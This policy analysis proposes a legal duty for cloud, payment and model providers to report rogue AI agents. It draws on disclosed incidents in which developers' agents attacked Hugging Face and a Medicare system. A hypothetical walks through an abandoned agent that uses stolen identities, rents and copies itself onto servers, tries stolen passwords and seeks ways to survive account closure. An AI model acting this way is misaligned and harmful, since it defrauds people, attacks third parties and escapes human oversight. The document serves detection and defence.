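| California's rules for urgent diseases | They cover only disease | 12 August | 29 |
| NIS2 | The harm was to another organisation, outside the EU | 13 August | 28 |
| CIRCIA (proposed) | The harm was to another organisation | 15 August | 26 |
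| RAISE Act (from 2027) | No injury or catastrophic damage | 15 August | 26 |
| SEC rule | OpenAI was not listed, and its own data was not in danger | 18 August, if it had judged the breach material on 12 August | 23 |
| SB 53 | No injury or catastrophic damage | 27 August | 14 |

OpenAI would have missed all of these deadlines by at least two weeks, including California's 15-day one. Having any deadline would have mattered far more than whether it was 24 or 72 hours.

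Reporting rules that bind only the victim would have been almost useless here. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September. If NIS2 had applied to the agency and its 24-hour deadline had run from then, its early warning would have been due on 16 September, 89 days after the break-in and six days after OpenAI's email. The agency could not have reported the break-in before it knew about it, and only the agent's developer seems to have been in a position to tell it.

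### How far these cases can be generalised

The sample has just five incidents and is not random, because it includes only those that developers or victims disclosed. Google did not disclose its incident until a newspaper enquired. Any incident that a company detected but never disclosed is missing from these figures, so the true reporting delays are probably longer.

The detection lags are probably underestimates as well. An incident from August 2026 that takes its developer six months to notice will not come to light until February 2027, so a count of the year's incidents made in December will include mostly those that developers noticed quickly.

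In all five cases the agent belonged to a developer that was testing it, training it or using it internally. This can make an incident harder or easier to detect. Tests of hacking ability often run without the usual safeguards, and OpenAI argues that the monitoring in its public products would have identified the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. But a developer can also search its own records of what each agent did, as OpenAI did when it found the Medicare breach. If an agent has no operator, or runs on a downloaded model, there may be nobody who has such records and is checking them.

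So these cases don't measure how quickly a cloud or payment provider would notice an agent that nobody controls. The closest case is the Hugging Face attack, in which agents used two outside hosting services. From 9 to 13 July they stored stolen credentials and other files in a user's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They also took over a customer's program running on Modal, a cloud provider, and attacked Hugging Face from there.

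OpenAI identified the account at Organization 1 by analysing files its agents had left behind, and Hugging Face found the same account in its own investigation. Both were tracing a break-in they already knew about. Modal has confirmed that the agents did not compromise its platform. Like the cloud provider in the earlier examples, Modal had a customer's machine attacking someone else while its own service worked normally.

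## A reporting duty for cloud, payment and model providers

A rogue agent's cloud, payment and model providers each hold part of the evidence about it. In the hypothetical case below, existing law would require only one of the three to report anything, and that report could arrive a month later and describe a different problem.

A small software company closes down and leaves an AI agent running with access to the company's cryptocurrency. The agent still has its last instruction, to find new customers, and it looks for new computers to run on before the company's servers go offline.

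| Hour | What the agent does | What the providers notice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Monday, 9 am) | Opens a payment account with a stranger's identity documents and turns cryptocurrency into a $4,000 card balance | The payment firm checks the documents, which are genuine |
| 1 | Rents two servers with the card | The cloud provider gains a customer |
| 2 | Buys access to a commercial model with the same card | The model provider gains a customer |
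| 9 | Rents six more servers and copies its program to them | The cloud provider sees a customer whose business is growing |
| 26 (Tuesday, 11 am) | Tries stolen passwords on a retailer's website | The retailer complains to the cloud provider, which asks the customer for a live call |
| 30 | Asks the model how to keep running if a host closes its account | The model provider's software flags the request, and staff ask the customer for a live call |
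| 31 | Opens five more payment accounts in other people's names | The payment firm's software links the six accounts |
| 34 (Tuesday, 7 pm) | Continues | The payment firm telephones the person named on the first account, who has never heard of it |
| 38 | Continues | Twelve hours have passed without a reply to the cloud provider |
| 42 (Wednesday, 3 am) | Continues | Twelve hours have passed without a reply to the model provider |

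### What each provider would make of it

| Provider | What it can see | What it would probably suspect | Must it report under existing law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment firm | Identity documents, balances and purchases | Identity theft | Yes, in the US, if it counts as a money services business: a suspicious activity report within 30 days |
| Cloud provider | The name and card on the account, eight busy machines, their traffic and one complaint | A hacker, or a customer whose server a hacker has taken over | No, because its own service works normally |
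| Model provider | Every request, including the results of earlier actions that the agent sends back to the model | A person using an automated hacking tool, or a developer testing an agent | Probably not, because nobody has suffered serious harm |

All three suspicions are reasonable, and all assume a person is behind the account. The payment firm's report would go to FinCEN and describe six false identities. It might mention that the money went to a cloud provider and a model provider, but the firm would have no reason to treat this as important. The EU requires hosts to report threats to life, but this duty would not apply to stolen passwords at a retailer.

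The model provider has the best evidence, since the agent's requests show what it is trying to do. But a conversation between an agent and a model looks much the same whether or not anyone reads the results. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, call distinguishing these two cases an important, unsolved challenge.

The law on the agent's own status doesn't fill the gap. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce by AI agents, asks who the "customer" is when an agent controls a wallet. It suggests that international guidance on money laundering would require the company that runs the infrastructure, not the agent, to carry out the identity checks. In this case the payment firm did carry them out, but they led to a stranger. The EU's AI Act places duties on organisations that use high-risk AI systems, but the organisation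 in this case no longer exists, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that these duties do not require organisations to anticipate an agent being repurposed or hijacked.

### What others have proposed

Several researchers and companies have designed reporting systems for AI incidents. None of the proposals below would legally require all three kinds of provider to report by a deadline.

Wei and Heim give advice on designing a reporting system but do not propose a complete one. They cover safety and rights incidents caused by general-purpose AI in the United States, but not how to detect them. Their most relevant advice here is to collect reports from many kinds of people when knowledge of an incident is spread among them. The US system for pesticide poisoning, for instance, takes reports from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and laboratories, each of whom may know only part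 of what happened.

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a legal duty on developers of the most advanced AI. Before releasing a system, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not threaten national security. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report within 24 hours of discovering it. A government agency could then coordinate an emergency response, investigate and require all relevant developers to improve their security.

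This trigger requires no injury. If the model provider had claimed that its model could not help an agent keep itself running, the request at hour 30 might be reportable. But a developer that made few claims would have few incidents to report. The proposal also covers only publicly released systems, and according to a footnote, consumers and companies building on a model may need their own way to report.

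CSET proposes a mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting, with a common data format and an independent agency to investigate serious incidents. "Relevant AI actors" would have to report in a timely manner. CSET uses UNESCO's definition of an AI actor, which covers anyone involved in at least one stage of an AI system's life cycle. That could arguably include a cloud provider, but a payment firm would more likely have to use the voluntary channel.

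The industry proposals come closer to including the companies in the example. On 4 August 2026 the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on a Shared AI Findings Exchange, through which organisations would learn confidentially from AI security incidents. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, belong to the coalition behind the exchange. The draft invites cloud and tool providers to join as well as AI developers.

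Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE), in which model and cloud providers would share signs that agents are carrying out cyberattacks. AI developers already have a body for sharing such information, the Frontier Model Forum, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that it admits only companies that develop or deploy frontier models, which excludes other cloud platforms.

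| Proposal | Who would report | First report | Cloud providers | Payment firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega | Developers of frontier AI, by law | Within 24 hours of discovery | No | No |
| CSET | "Relevant AI actors" by law, others voluntarily | In a timely manner | Possibly by law | Probably only voluntarily |
| SAFE | Organisations that join | Within four business days | Yes | Not named |
| ACE | Organisations that join | Ideally in near real time | Yes | Not named |

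### A possible design

A legislature could assemble most of a duty for all three providers from rules that already exist or that others have drafted.

| Part | Suggested choice | Main alternative | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Listed facts that a provider can observe | A finding that nobody controls the agent | The SAFE draft and disease lists |
| Certainty | Reasonable suspicion | Confirmation | Disease notification |
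| Deadline | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72, final report a month later | One report in 72 hours or 15 days | NIS2 |
| Recipient | One agency with no power to punish the reporter | Each provider's usual regulator | The US Coast Guard's reporting centre and NASA's aviation system |
| Use of reports | Finding and stopping the agent, and warning others | Any government purpose | Disease confidentiality rules and CIRCIA |
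| Safe harbour | Protection for reports made in good faith | No formal protection | Iowa's disease law and CIRCIA |
| Penalty | Fines for wilful or systemic failure | A fine for every missed case | The 2026 proposals for US banks |

### A trigger that providers can apply

If the law required reports of "uncontrolled agents", each provider in the example could truthfully say it hadn't found one. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the state laws. Those laws require a developer to judge deception and catastrophic risk before it reports, although the report is meant to supply the information needed to judge them.

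The trigger could instead require one fact from each column below.

| Nobody answers for the account | Harm or spread |
|---|---|
| The customer does not respond to a request for a live call within 12 hours | Logs or a credible complaint show an attack on someone else's system |
| The person named on the account says that it is not theirs | A program copies itself to newly rented or hijacked machines |
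| The company named on the account has closed | One user opens accounts under several names |
| | Requests to a model seek ways to survive the closure of an account |

Constant use and prompt payment are not on either list, because they describe ordinary customers. A response to the call would prove little, since a capable agent can write an email and may be able to imitate a voice. Silence is more informative but isn't conclusive, because a shop owner on holiday whose server a hacker has taken over would also meet both conditions. In that case the report would be wrong about the agent, but the owner should still be told about the hacker.

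The SAFE draft also bases reporting on events, such as unauthorised access to an outside system. It states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company would have to report even if its agent had mistaken a real website for a practice target. A provider also wouldn't have to decide whether software can act maliciously.

Vague triggers have worked less well than lists, though lists go out of date and a company's lawyers may read them narrowly. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers, faced with unclear rules on which safety documents to hand over, denied that defects existed. One of them later recalled its cars for the defect it had denied. A legislature could let the agency amend the list, as California's health department can. It could also add a general entry for any other activity that gives a provider reason to suspect an uncontrolled agent. Providers should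 probably face no penalty for misreading that entry until courts or officials have clarified it.

The listed facts should be enough to require a provider to report a suspected case, because this field has no equivalent of a laboratory test to confirm one. A provider that waited for confirmation might not report until the agent had left. In the example, the payment firm meets both conditions at hour 34, the cloud provider at hour 38 and the model provider at hour 42.

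### When 24 hours is soon enough

If each provider used its full 24 hours, the last early warning would arrive 66 hours after the agent opened its first account, early on Thursday morning. With a 72-hour deadline it would arrive on Saturday, and with California's 15-day deadline it would arrive after nearly 17 days.

The first notice could be short, giving the account's identifiers, the facts that triggered the report, and whether the provider had stopped the activity. The fuller report would add what the provider had learned about the agent's tools, other accounts and victims. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has the same first two stages for manufacturers of digital products, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains. SAFE allows more time, with a preliminary public report within 30 days, where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90.

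Arnold and Llerena think many incidents, including ones like the attack on Hugging Face, could have more relaxed deadlines so that the company can concentrate on containing them. This seems right when a developer can shut down its own test, but a cloud provider that closes one account can't tell whether the same agent is running elsewhere. The 24-hour deadline could therefore apply only when the agent may still be active, and a monthly summary could cover the rest.

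Whether 24 hours is soon enough depends on how quickly the agent spreads. The next table uses the earlier doubling formula for disease outbreaks to calculate how many servers the agent runs on. Both doubling times are assumptions. The table also assumes that the agent runs on eight servers when the reporting period begins, that officials and providers need two days to act on the report, and that they can shut down at most 100 servers together.

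| Reporting deadline | Servers when action begins, if the number doubles every day | Servers when action begins, if it doubles every ten days |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 8 × 2³ = 64 | 8 × 2^0.3 ≈ 10 |
| 72 hours | 8 × 2⁵ = 256 | 8 × 2^0.5 ≈ 11 |
| 15 days | 8 × 2¹⁷ ≈ 1 million | 8 × 2^1.7 ≈ 26 |

For the faster agent, only the 24-hour deadline keeps the number of servers below 100. For the slower one, all three deadlines do. On these assumptions, a 15-day deadline is too slow if the number of servers doubles in less than about 4.7 days, a 72-hour deadline if it doubles in less than about 33 hours, and a 24-hour deadline if it doubles in less than about 20 hours. If the number doubled every few hours, no reporting duty would work fast enough, and providers would have to stop the agent automatically.

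The figure of one million is not a forecast, because an agent would have to pay for the machines it rented. If a server costs $2 an hour, eight of them cost $384 a day. An agent that started with eight servers and $4,000, and doubled the number of servers daily, would run out of money on the fourth day unless it earned or stole more. The payment firm is therefore important, because freezing the account could stop the growth in rented machines even if nobody had found them all. Hijacked machines cost the agent nothing, so the formula better describes how those would spread.

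### One recipient for three reports

Anyone who compared the three accounts would see that they share a card number, but at present nobody would compare them. The payment firm reports to FinCEN, the cloud provider could volunteer a report to CISA, and the model provider would probably just close the account. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that when a payment agent relies on outside models and cloud tools, a supervisor may need to inspect the model, the payment records and the chain of suppliers together.

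Wei and Heim describe the US Coast Guard's National Response Center as a precedent for a single recipient. It accepts reports of events as different as chemical spills and railway accidents and forwards each to the agencies responsible, so a reporter needs to know only one telephone number. A recipient for agent reports would also have to match related reports before forwarding them, preferably through account identifiers that software could compare.

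Matching reports across providers could greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a million customers each use all three providers, and ten of those customers are rogue agents. Each provider's warning signs appear for 90% of the agents and 1% of everyone else. A provider working alone would report about 10,000 customers, nine of them agents. If the providers' mistakes were unrelated, only about eight customers would appear in all three sets of reports, and seven of them would be agents.

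In practice, the mistakes would be related, because all three companies may mistakenly report a human fraudster who uses automated tools. If there were 100 such fraudsters and every provider reported them all, about 108 customers would appear in all three sets of reports, including the same seven agents. About one in 15 of those customers would be an agent, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 of the customers reported by a single provider. The method would still miss about three of the ten agents, so the recipient should also look at customers reported by only two providers.

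The companies could run such a system themselves. The ACE proposal is modelled on the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to pool signs of online fraud. The exchange has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of those it shares are new to the organisation that receives them. This is good evidence that companies see signs of fraud that others miss, though it doesn't measure how much fraud the exchange prevents. ACE might also collect raw data from its members continuously, which would be far more intrusive than a report about one suspicious account.

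A government agency that receives the reports could require them from companies that would not volunteer them. But Wei and Heim warn that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that make it look bad, and say that companies trust an agency more if it can't punish them. This favours sending reports to an agency without enforcement powers over the reporter and having a separate body enforce the duty to report.

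The agency that receives the report should have to answer within 24 hours where possible, as authorities do under NIS2, and warn other providers. Otherwise, the agent could move to a new host while the first three companies waited for a reply. In the meantime, the providers should be free to suspend the machines running an attack. They could keep a copy of the evidence, which under SAFE includes the agent's prompts, tool use, identities and permissions. The provider should also contact any victim it can identify, because the agency might not know the victim's systems, as in the Medicare case.

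### Limits on use and the safe harbour

A report about an agent is also a report about a customer, who may be innocent. The recipient should be allowed to use the report to find the agent, stop it and warn others, but not to look for unrelated offences. It could pass evidence of a serious crime to the police under the usual legal procedures. After a fixed period, it should delete reports that turn out to be mistaken.

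In the United States, the duty would need an exception to the Stored Communications Act, limited to account details and technical signs of an attack. Police would still need legal authority to read the customer's files. The duty should cover only what a provider learns from complaints and its ordinary security work, because a general duty to search would raise the constitutional problem that has kept Congress from requiring hosts to search for abuse images.

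The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already shields US companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they voluntarily share signs of a cyber threat with the federal government or one another. The law lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The latest extension expires on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

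Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on 1 November to renew the information sharing law for ten years in the annual defence bill. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the bill contains a ten-year renewal and the Senate version does not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include limits on how the government deals with social media companies.

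The uncertainty appears to have done only modest damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share. Cloud and payment firms that reported agents would often be new to sharing.

Daniel also thought the law's definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, though he would like Congress to update them. The definitions fit the attack on the retailer better than the payment firm's evidence, since six accounts in false names may not be a sign of a cyber threat. A new duty should therefore have its own safe harbour, which would cover honest mistakes and wouldn't lapse if Congress failed to renew another law.

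### Penalties that don't reward bad reports

Heavy fines can lead banks to over-report. To avoid this, the law should follow the direction of the US banking reforms and punish only companies that conceal a known case or repeatedly ignore complaints. A company that weighed the listed facts and made a reasonable mistake would not be fined.

Providers should not be fined for early warnings that turn out to be wrong. But the law could penalise deliberately false reports and exclude them from the safe harbour, since a provider might use one against a competitor or an unwanted customer.

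### Can providers recognise an agent?

Some agents would escape notice. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents that carry out attacks to vary their methods and blend in with legitimate software. They cite a study in which six of 30 agents already imitated human web traffic, although these were ordinary commercial products.

The proposed trigger avoids part of this difficulty because a provider can report an attack from an account that nobody takes responsibility for without knowing whether a person or an AI agent controls it. But an agent that attacked nobody, used one convincing identity and replied to messages would not meet the conditions for a report. The duty would catch careless or aggressive agents first, so the number of reports would be a poor estimate of how many agents existed.

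Decoys could reveal some of the others. Amazon's cloud business already runs a large decoy network called MadPot. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing false passwords, wallets and computing resources where an agent trying to sustain itself would look for them. In a study they cite, all 120 professional security testers who explored a network containing decoys interacted with them, including those the researchers had warned. Agents may be more cautious than people, and a decoy detects only the agents that interact with it.

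### Surveillance and defensive reporting

A privacy advocate could reasonably object that a reporting duty may lead companies to watch their customers more closely, even if it doesn't require them to search for cases. A provider that fears missing a case has a reason to scan more conversations and keep more logs. Model providers hold especially sensitive material because people discuss their health, work and relationships with chatbots.

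Limiting the trigger and the penalties reduces this risk but does not remove it. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, which would suit the monthly summaries but not the early warning, because its recipient needs to match individual accounts. The agency could publish how many reports it received from each kind of provider and how many proved useful, so that legislators could narrow the trigger if most reports concerned innocent people.

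Providers could also report too little, because a company that didn't look for problems would find few, as with Apple and abuse images. Providers should at least have to keep a working address for complaints and read what arrives. Doing so would have been enough to start the cloud provider's inquiry in the example.

### Reports as evidence against the reporter

The model provider probably has the most to fear from reporting, since its report would show that its model had helped an agent attack someone, and the retailer's lawyers would want to read it. Wei and Heim found that legal uncertainty and fear of liability are among the most common reasons people and companies give for not reporting. In one survey, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers could not obtain the report.

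SAFE has no formal safe harbour. Its organisers expect companies to take part because security teams already share information about threats, and an Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback". That may be true of companies that join voluntarily, but it is weaker evidence of how a company would act when it has just found something embarrassing.

A safe harbour should keep the report out of lawsuits and enforcement actions over the incident, but leave the underlying facts open to investigation. If it protected the facts too, a negligent company could escape responsibility for an incident by reporting it. Because the facts could still be used against them, companies might write less down, a response to litigation that Wei and Heim also describe. A duty to preserve the relevant logs would limit this if it began when the provider first received a complaint rather than when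 the provider finished investigating.

### Agents beyond the duty's reach

An agent could rent servers from a host in a country without the duty, or run a model whose weights anyone can download.

| How the agent runs | Who could still report it |
|---|---|
| Rented servers and a commercial model | All three providers |
| Rented servers and a downloaded model | The cloud provider and the payment firm |
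| A host outside the duty and a commercial model | The model provider, and any payment firm the duty covers |
| Hijacked computers and a downloaded model | The victims, and a payment firm if the agent moves money through one |
| A private computer, a downloaded model and no purchases | Nobody, until it attacks someone |

Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept that attacks from independently operated machines running open models will remain hard to observe under any scheme. A legislature could extend the duty to foreign hosts that sell to its residents by making them appoint a local representative, as NIS2 does. The duty would still be hard to enforce against a small host with no assets in the country.

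This objection limits what the duty can achieve, but it doesn't show that the duty would be useless. To avoid detection by all three providers, an agent has to find a willing host, obtain a capable model and pay without an intermediary. Each step takes time and may expose the agent. But if most rogue agents routinely took all three steps, the money would be better spent helping victims detect attacks.

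### Who would act on the reports?

No US agency looks ready to receive and act on these reports around the clock. Atlantic Council's *Securing Cloud Infrastructure for AI* (2026) describes leadership gaps, uncertain funding and competing priorities at the institutions responsible for cloud security. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA was issuing fewer alerts and that NIST was adding context to only some of the software weaknesses it catalogued. He blamed cuts to staff and funding for both.

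State agencies may be no better placed. Arnold and Llerena argue that a report is of little use to a state office with limited authority, and note that some state laws restrict sharing what companies disclose about their internal use of AI. CSET's investigators would mainly establish causes and recommend improvements, while Ortega would give a federal agency power to contain incidents. Containing the agent in the example would require somebody with that power, or at least somebody who could persuade several companies to act together before the weekend.

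A legislature could first require reports only about agents that are still attacking others, which would limit the number of early reports, and add the remaining cases later. It should also fund the agency that will receive the reports before the duty takes effect. To test the agency, three providers could send it matching practice reports at 3 am on a Sunday. If nobody had connected the reports by Monday morning, the agency would not be ready for a 24-hour deadline.
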